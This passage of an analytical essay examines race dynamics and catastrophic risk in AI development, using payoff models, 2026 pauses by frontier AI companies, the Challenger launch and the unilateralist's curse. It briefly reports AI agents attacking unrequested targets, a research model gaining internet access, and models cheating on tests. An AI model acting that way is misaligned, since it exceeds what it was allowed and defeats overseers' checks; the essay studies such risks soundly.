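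The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. A hazard of 4.9% a month, sustained for 30 months, gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. The learn-then-replay plan is much safer because its hazard stays below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk should set a limit for the whole period as well as a monthly ceiling, since a company could obey the ceiling every month and still probably cause a catastrophe.

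Gan concludes that measuring the productivity of safety research would make these promises easier to make. Researchers can already measure whether a technique makes models cheat less in tests. But they would also need to know how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and testing is weakest for this kind of failure. Until there is better evidence, a regulator can make the promises conditional by stating the lowest productivity at which they hold and the longest delay she would accept if productivity turned out to be lower.

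## How competition changes the case for waiting

The developer in the release example could lose her opportunity by waiting, but she could always avoid the catastrophe by not releasing. A rival takes that protection away, because the rival's version can cause the same catastrophe.

### A rival in the release example

Suppose a rival is building an equally risky version of the technology. If the rival releases first and the technology is safe, the developer gets only 20, because the rival takes most of the market. If the technology is dangerous, she loses 1,000 as before. With *p* at 5%, the expected value of being overtaken is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −31.

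Let *r* be the chance that the rival releases during her year of testing. Waiting is then worth

60.5(1 − *r*) − 31*r* = 60.5 − 91.5*r*

Releasing at once is worth 45, so waiting is better only if *r* is below 15.5/91.5, or about 17%. The limit was 26% when the worst that could happen during the year was losing the opportunity.

If the rival is certain to release within the year, her options are:

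- Release now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*
- Wait: 20(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*

Both lines contain the same catastrophe term, 1,000*p*, so it cancels when they are compared. Releasing is better by 80(1 − *p*), however bad the catastrophe would be. At a *p* of 50%, she would expect to lose 450 by releasing and 490 by waiting, so she would release. If she abandoned the technology, she would expect to lose 500, because the rival would release anyway and she would have no share of the market.

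This argument for preemption, or acting early so that a rival does not act first, depends on three assumptions: the technology is equally dangerous whoever releases it, being first is worth much more than being second, and the rivals can't agree to wait. The table changes one number at a time and keeps *p* at 5% for her own version.

| Change | She should release at once if *r* is above |
|---|---|
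| None | 17% |
| The rival's version is certain to be safe | 38% |
| The rival's version has a 10% chance of being dangerous | 11% |
| Second place is worth 80 instead of 20 | 45% |
| The catastrophe costs 2,000 instead of 1,000 | 35% |

The last row is important because a worse catastrophe makes her more patient. The catastrophe cancels out completely only when *r* is 100%, so "if we don't, they will" is a much stronger argument than "if we don't, they might".

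With many rivals, though, *r* can be high even if each of them is cautious. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing within the year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on human-level AI in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Very few of those programs could have trained a frontier model, so the number of serious competitors was much smaller.

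The developer's own behavior can also change *r*. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose the developer puts *r* at 10%, low enough that she should wait, but hurries just in case. If the rival notices and hurries too, *r* might rise to 50%, and she would wrongly conclude that she had been right to hurry.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

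In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winning team's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

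If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, then each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = μ / (*ne*)

or full safety if this is more than 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both reduce safety. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams accept a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams accept an 80% chance.

If all the skill levels are public and the best team leads by Δ, it chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*

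again with a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the second team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. The next table averages over every possible lead, for two teams with μ at 1.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if skills are unknown | Chance of disaster if skills are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can add a little safety and lose only a little of its chance of winning, whereas a team that knows it is barely ahead would lose the race by doing the same. Public information makes a team with a large lead safer, but in these examples the added risk in close races outweighs that benefit.

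An enmity of 1 is extreme, since it means a team would be as unhappy with a rival's safe AI as with a disaster. The result also concerns information about skill, and the model contains no agreements, so it doesn't show that checking whether rivals keep their promises would be harmful.

### Two models that seem to contradict each other

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do all human intellectual work). Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the probability that the AGI is safe, *D* what each country loses in a catastrophe, *I* the leader's investment, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are:

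- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both, so it cancels, and leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because when *V* falls within it, a country will deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

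For example, let π be 95% and *I* be 10, and suppose the winner takes everything.

| Each country's loss in a catastrophe | A country deploys if the prize is above | The leader expects to gain if it is above | The two together expect to gain if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 63 | 116 |
| 10,000 | 10.5 | 537 | 1,063 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse does nothing to restrain either country, and it widens the suicide region.

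Tan adds that good intentions can make the race worse. Suppose one country thinks its own AGI would be 95% safe and its rival's only 90% safe. With *D* at 1,000, that difference adds 50 to the value of going first, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The rival may also believe that its own AGI would be the safer one.

Tan proposes two remedies. Under the first, private liability, a developer would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if she deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2*D*, the combined loss of both countries. He concedes that nobody could pay this if *D* were the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

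His formula is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be dangerous, but in his description she loses it whenever she deploys without a certificate. If she is sure to lose it, a deposit of 2(1 − π)*D* is enough, or 100 instead of 2,000 in the first row of the table. The certificate would then have to be trustworthy, which is hard to ensure when tests miss rare failures.

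The second remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", an advance commitment to redistribute the profits from AGI. In the first row, the follower would need about 45% of the prize. With an equal split, nobody would gain by being first. But Tan also assumes the winner will dominate its rival completely, and it is unclear who could make such a winner pay.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, as Tan summarizes it, two players choose whether to develop AGI safely or race. If the expected harm from an AGI that escapes control is greater than the advantage of being first, mutual restraint is stable, meaning neither player gains by racing while the other holds back.

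The release example can produce both results. Suppose two developers each decide whether to release now or wait, without knowing the other's choice. If both wait, they rely on the same test. If they make the same choice, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one developer's expected payoffs when *p* is 5%.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Her choice | If the rival waits | If the rival releases |
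|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Wait | 26.3 | −31 |
| 1,000 | Release | 45 | 7 |
| 2,000 | Wait | 1.3 | −81 |
| 2,000 | Release | −5 | −43 |

When the loss is 1,000, each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and get 7, although they would have got 26.3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is above about 1,750, for example 2,000, a developer who expects her rival to wait should wait too, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. But if she expects her rival to release, she should release at any loss, as in Tan's model.

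The two models disagree because they start at different points. Abraham and colleagues consider players who can still choose whether to begin a race. Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will keep going, so he compares leading with following and leaves out the case where nobody deploys. His claim that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a rational player therefore holds only for a player who is sure that the rival won't stop.

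Still, even stable restraint can break down, and this is more likely the more each side doubts the other. With a loss of 2,000, the developer should wait only if she thinks the chance that her rival will release is below about 14%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people respond to rivals in this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money, but also a growing risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper concludes that early choices, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind encouraged unsafe development, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain it. However, each participant's risk affected only that participant, so the experiment did not test what people do when one player's mistake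 ruins both.

### The German bomb

The United States and Britain began working on an atomic bomb mainly because they feared Germany would build one first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. Coming second might have meant losing the war, so even a modest chance of a German bomb was a good reason to start.

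In 1942, German officials decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and their physicists continued with a much smaller program of reactor research. The Allies did not know this, so they set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to find out what the Germans had achieved. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, the team found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading physicist in the German program. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

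Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and was gone by the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. The others carried on and tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, accepting whatever risk of igniting the atmosphere their calculations had missed.

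Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues said they stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Ending the war sooner may have been a good reason to continue, but it was unrelated to the risk of being overtaken, since Japan was far from building a bomb.

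The fear that "if we don't, they will" was thus reasonable in 1939, but it was false by 1942, and secrecy kept the Allies from learning this for more than two years. By the time they did, the project no longer depended on its original justification. In the release example, a developer who learns that *r* has fallen from 30% to zero should go back to waiting, which is again worth 60.5 instead of 33. She is more likely to do this if she wrote down in advance what evidence would make her stop.

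The bomb project also helped create the next rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, using designs that spies had taken from Los Alamos. Soviet physicists would almost certainly have built one eventually, but the American project gave them a reason to hurry. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning that racing leads opponents to race too.

### Frontier AI companies slow down

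In 2026 the two leading American AI companies each delayed some of their own work while saying that rivals made this harder. OpenAI went first, after the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, also attributed the delay to the possibility that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

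In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

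Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists how he wanted to use the time: fixing weaknesses in security and monitoring, researching alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), studying what happens inside models, and developing better tests. He therefore met one condition for a useful delay, having a plan to learn something from it.

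His proposal had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, so the second step would need help from governments.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether rivals had similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

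In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require testing, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and allow models to be blocked if their safeguards lag behind their abilities. He still opposed a complete halt because he thought it would be infeasible, might let authoritarian states build AI first, and would sacrifice great benefits, and because he believed companies could build AI safely.

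Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had moved more than 100 employees from work on capabilities to safety and security.

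WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident caused the delay. He called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The nonprofit METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months a year earlier.

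Tan predicts that "warning shots" (disasters that people survive) will not slow the race to AGI, because the winner would still take everything. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since OpenAI slowed down and Amodei cited the incident as a reason for others to slow down too. But OpenAI's two general pauses each lasted two weeks or less, and a company can accept a pause that short without giving up its place in the race.

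### A rival's release as a reason to relax safeguards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

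The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The argument for it resembles the cancellation in the release example. If anyone can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's model, a developer may achieve little by blocking them in its own. But the argument fails when each model could cause a separate catastrophe. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping control, releasing both nearly doubles the risk, to 9.75%.

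OpenAI's third condition could exclude such cases, but OpenAI would judge whether its conditions were met, while under pressure from the rival. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to weaken their rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

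### Governments respond

Several of Amodei's competitors supported his September essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as agreeing that the industry needed to pace frontier development. The American and Chinese governments, which matter most, were much less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

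China had some reason to think so. Amodei's plan included restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so he was asking China to cooperate on safety while other countries tried to keep it behind. In Tan's terms, China would have to give up the race without getting a larger share of the prize.

On September 29, six technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Under the accord, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms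 as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord may improve safety within each company, but it does little about the competition between them.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development.

### Objections to the companies' pauses

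Critics have accused Anthropic of announcing a delay that nobody can check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. The company will also decide which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait.

One piece of outside evidence supports the claim that the delay happened. In an October 26 filing before its stock market debut, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. The filing doesn't show how long the delay was or whether the time was well spent.

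Others think the proposals are self-serving. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let them shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators.

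A company's financial interest is a good reason to examine its proposal closely, but the proposal could still be right. The speed limit would apply to Anthropic and the few other companies near the frontier, so it would not obviously burden a small startup. Le Pogam's point about regulators is harder to answer, because an agency that can stop a dangerous model could also stop a competitor's safe one.

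Some critics want the companies to do far more. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, and that it had held back an earlier model, Mythos, for four months with much less publicity. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but finds them inadequate. Zvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how Anthropic would notice if they couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every country joined.

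The release example suggests that a short delay can be worthwhile even if it achieves little. Waiting six weeks reduces the developer's expected benefits by about 1.1, so safety work only has to lower *p* from 5% to 4.9% to make up for the loss. If there is a 5% chance that a rival releases during those weeks, the work has to lower *p* to about 4.5%. Whether Anthropic's delay was long enough therefore depends on what its researchers achieve by January, and Zvi is right to ask for a fuller safety argument.

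### What joint restraint needs

A company that waits alone suffers all the losses from waiting and can't stop its rivals from going ahead. Waiting together would solve this if each company could detect cheating, could survive being cheated once, and had enough time to wait.

An agreement to wait works only if the parties can detect cheating soon enough to respond. Suppose a secret project needs six months to gain a decisive lead. If the others discover it after one month, they have lost a month and can restart their own work, but if they discover it after seven, the cheater has gained that lead while they kept to the agreement. Large training runs need huge data centers, which are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see a better training method or an AI system improving its successor. Faster progress also leaves less time to detect cheating.

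Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check what companies do. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, so that the industry can agree on thresholds for stronger safeguards. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from OpenAI's own code and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that they are hard to compare between companies, so although they are a start, no rival should rely on them for its safety.

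Tan warns that monitoring could be dangerous near the end of the race to AGI. A country that learns its rival is far from finishing has time to be careful, but one that learns its rival is almost done may rush out an unsafe system. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found a similar danger when competitors' skill levels are public. Monitoring is therefore safer when countries have agreed how to respond to what it reveals, and when the loser would still get something.

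The prize for second place also determines how much trust the developers need. In the two-developer example with a loss of 2,000, first place is worth 100 and second place is worth 20 if the technology is safe.

| First place | Second place | She should wait if the rival's chance of releasing is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 14% |
| 75 | 45 | 68% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% |

Sharing the benefits would reduce the need for perfect monitoring, and would be easier to arrange before anyone knew who would win.

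A conditional promise can also limit a developer's losses if its rivals cheat. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. The writer dismissed the pledge, arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. That criticism is fair if nobody follows up on the promise. But a developer that could lose heavily by waiting alone has good reason to make its promise conditional, and if all its rivals made the same promise and could check one another, they could stop together.

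Finally, a delay reduces a developer's lead. If American companies are only a few months apart, none of them can pause alone for long without falling behind. Together they are 6 to 12 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, so they could delay jointly even without China's agreement. Gan's plan to spend 12 months on safety research would use up the whole lead even if it is 12 months. A longer delay would need either a larger lead or an agreement with China. Restrictions on chip sales might increase the lead, but they also give China less reason to agree.

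## Burden of proof, acceptable risk and who decides

Developers who agree to wait still have to decide what would justify going ahead. The evidence about a new technology is often inconclusive, and the burden of proof determines what a developer should do by default in that case. If the burden is on others, she may release the technology unless someone shows that it is dangerous. If the burden is on her, as in strong versions of the precautionary principle, she must hold it back unless she shows that it is safe.

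Releasing by default in doubtful cases lets some dangerous technologies through, while holding back by default blocks some safe ones. Suppose the developer in the release example can only release or abandon the technology, and a review has ended without a clear answer. If she releases it and it is dangerous, she loses 1,000. If she abandons it and it is safe, she forgoes a gain of 100. Holding back is therefore the better default if more than one in 11 of the technologies that leave reviewers undecided are dangerous. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold falls to about one in 100. Criminal courts presume innocence for a similar reason, since they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

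Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. A developer who may release a technology unless others find a danger has little reason to look for one, and outsiders may lack the access or money to look themselves. If she has to show that the technology is safe, she will pay for the research, though she will also want it to find the technology safe.

### The Challenger launch

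On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching because of the cold.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* uses testimony to reconstruct the argument over whether to launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past the first ring in two joints. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Thiokol's engineers recommended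 not launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers pointed out that soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that much more had leaked on the cold launch, but he had no data to quantify his concern. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy testified that he may have used some of those words, and that he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

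Thiokol's managers conferred for about thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Boisjoly recalled that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund testified that NASA had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but this time "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he noticed only days later that the roles had switched.

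Nobody could have proved before the launch that the seals in Challenger's boosters would fail. The two boosters had six field joints, and five held that morning. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, remarked that if the engineers had proved that every seal would fail, they would have been wrong.

They could have made a stronger case, though. When the commission plotted only the flights with damaged O-rings against temperature, damage seemed to occur in warm and cold weather alike. When it added the undamaged flights, a link to cold appeared. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there was less than a half-percent chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that NASA would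 probably have decided differently if it had seen all the data, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* says it is unclear whether anyone had brought the data together by then.

Even with the full comparison, no one could have known what would happen at 26°F, far colder than any earlier launch. That uncertainty would have been enough to stop the launch if Thiokol had needed to show that it was safe, but the engineers were instead required to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't. Waiting for a warmer day would have done very little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, so NASA should have required proof that the launch was safe.

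### Rules fixed in advance

If people set a rule before they know which launch it will stop, nobody has to win a late-night argument with an angry customer to stop that launch. NASA had such a rule. In July 1985, after the primary O-ring in a joint failed, Mulloy put a formal constraint on further launches, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

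NASA and Thiokol had also relaxed their standards. At first they expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found that when flights showed damage, they increased how much damage they considered acceptable. In 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, but it kept flying the shuttle. A rule gives little protection if the person responsible for the schedule can waive it, so waivers should need approval from someone without that responsibility.

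Mulloy's objection had some merit. 53°F was the coldest temperature the shuttle had flown at, not a measured limit, and a rule against going beyond past experience would have prevented the first shuttle flight. He also worried that a permanent limit of 53°F might ground the shuttle until spring.

A rule can be less rigid without being easy to evade if it is easier to tighten than to loosen. An engineer who found a new danger could stop one launch immediately, but the hold would expire unless a review confirmed it. Relaxing the rule would require a review first, and the change would apply only to later launches. Mulloy was right that the eve of a launch is a bad time to rewrite the criteria, but the delay from a mistaken last-minute hold is less serious than the deaths a mistaken last-minute waiver may cause.

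### Numerical limits on risk

A rule can also set an acceptable level of risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of accidental death, and it set a similar goal for cancer. It also uses a benchmark that is easier to check, at most one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. British regulators treat a risk to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

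Engineers estimate the chance of core damage at a nuclear plant by multiplying the chances of the failures that would lead to it. If the plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators fail one time in 100, and the last emergency system fails one time in ten, the combined chance is one in 10,000 a year. This assumes that the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators.

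Regulators can compare such estimates with experience, which nobody can do for human extinction. Five commercial reactor cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the rate set by the American benchmark, though the benchmark did not apply to most of those reactors.

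When nobody can measure a risk, the burden of proof may affect the decision more than the limit does. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1% and experts' estimates of the risk range from 0.1% to 20%. The developer can release the technology if others have to show that the risk is above the limit, but not if she has to show that it is below.

A limit still helps her work out what evidence she needs. With *p* at 5%, a technology that passes the half-reliable test still has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. To get below 1%, she would need a test that catches at least 81% of dangers. A limit can also settle cases where the estimated risk is far from it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023. Someone who accepts that estimate can conclude that the risk exceeds a 1% limit without measuring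 it precisely.

There is no agreed limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which they would still let AI development continue, and gave his own as 2%. He accepts some risk because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't name a figure, but says his would be far below the present risk, which he judges to be a double-digit percentage. He points out that even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of vast losses.

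Limits for ordinary accidents don't extend well to accidents that could kill everyone. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites allow an accident that kills ten people at most once in 100,000 years, and the limit becomes 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. For eight billion deaths, the formula gives a limit of roughly 10⁻²³ a year, and no safety argument could show that a risk is anywhere near that low.

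Häggström also warns against applying a Faust parameter to each model separately, because small risks add up. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A limit for AI should therefore cover a whole series of models from all companies, so someone has to divide it among the companies.

In practice, AI companies mostly set limits on capabilities instead, as in their if-then commitments, because they can test a model's capabilities. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that these limits include a margin of safety. It also recommends that governments, academics and civil society help set them, since regulators do not let food and drug companies be the only judges of their own products' safety.

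### When any one of several people can act

Suppose five laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that this can happen even if the laboratories aren't racing and each wants only what is best for everyone, because the most optimistic laboratory decides whether the technology is released.

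One example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The laboratories can share their data and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. If they can't share them, each can correct for the curse on its own, as careful bidders do at an auction. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item most, so careful bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Similarly, a laboratory that favors release should ask what it would believe if it knew all the others had decided against release.

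The last remedy is to leave the decision to a group or institution, even if one disagrees with the result. The laboratories could follow existing law or take a vote. The table assumes that each laboratory also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe technology dangerous.

| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous technology | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
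| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the reverse of the curse. If any laboratory can veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and a safe technology has a 41% chance of never being released. The best voting rule depends on how bad each of the two errors is. If *p* is 5% and the payoffs are those in the release example, a simple majority does best. If the loss is a million instead of 1,000, requiring four votes does best. But voting helps only if the laboratories make different mistakes. If they all make the same errors because they rely on the same flawed test, every row becomes 10%.

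Deference can also block good acts, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn bets, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those people would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that the vote could include outsiders.

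*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should identify a specific harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. These examples are weak because neither was disagreeing with well-meaning colleagues about the common good, and the damage would have been limited if either had misjudged. One reader's comment on the essay offers a sensible compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People can then challenge the majority's reasoning without taking an irreversible step alone.

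Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks it matters whether anyone can catch a mistake later. In his example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will expose any danger. Armstrong considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and expects future AI to combine all three.

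### Consent

A vote among developers would still leave out almost everyone who bears the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The head of an AI company, by contrast, has asked few people or none.

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient may refuse. If everyone affected by a technology had this right, a single refusal would stop it, and large projects would become impossible. Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

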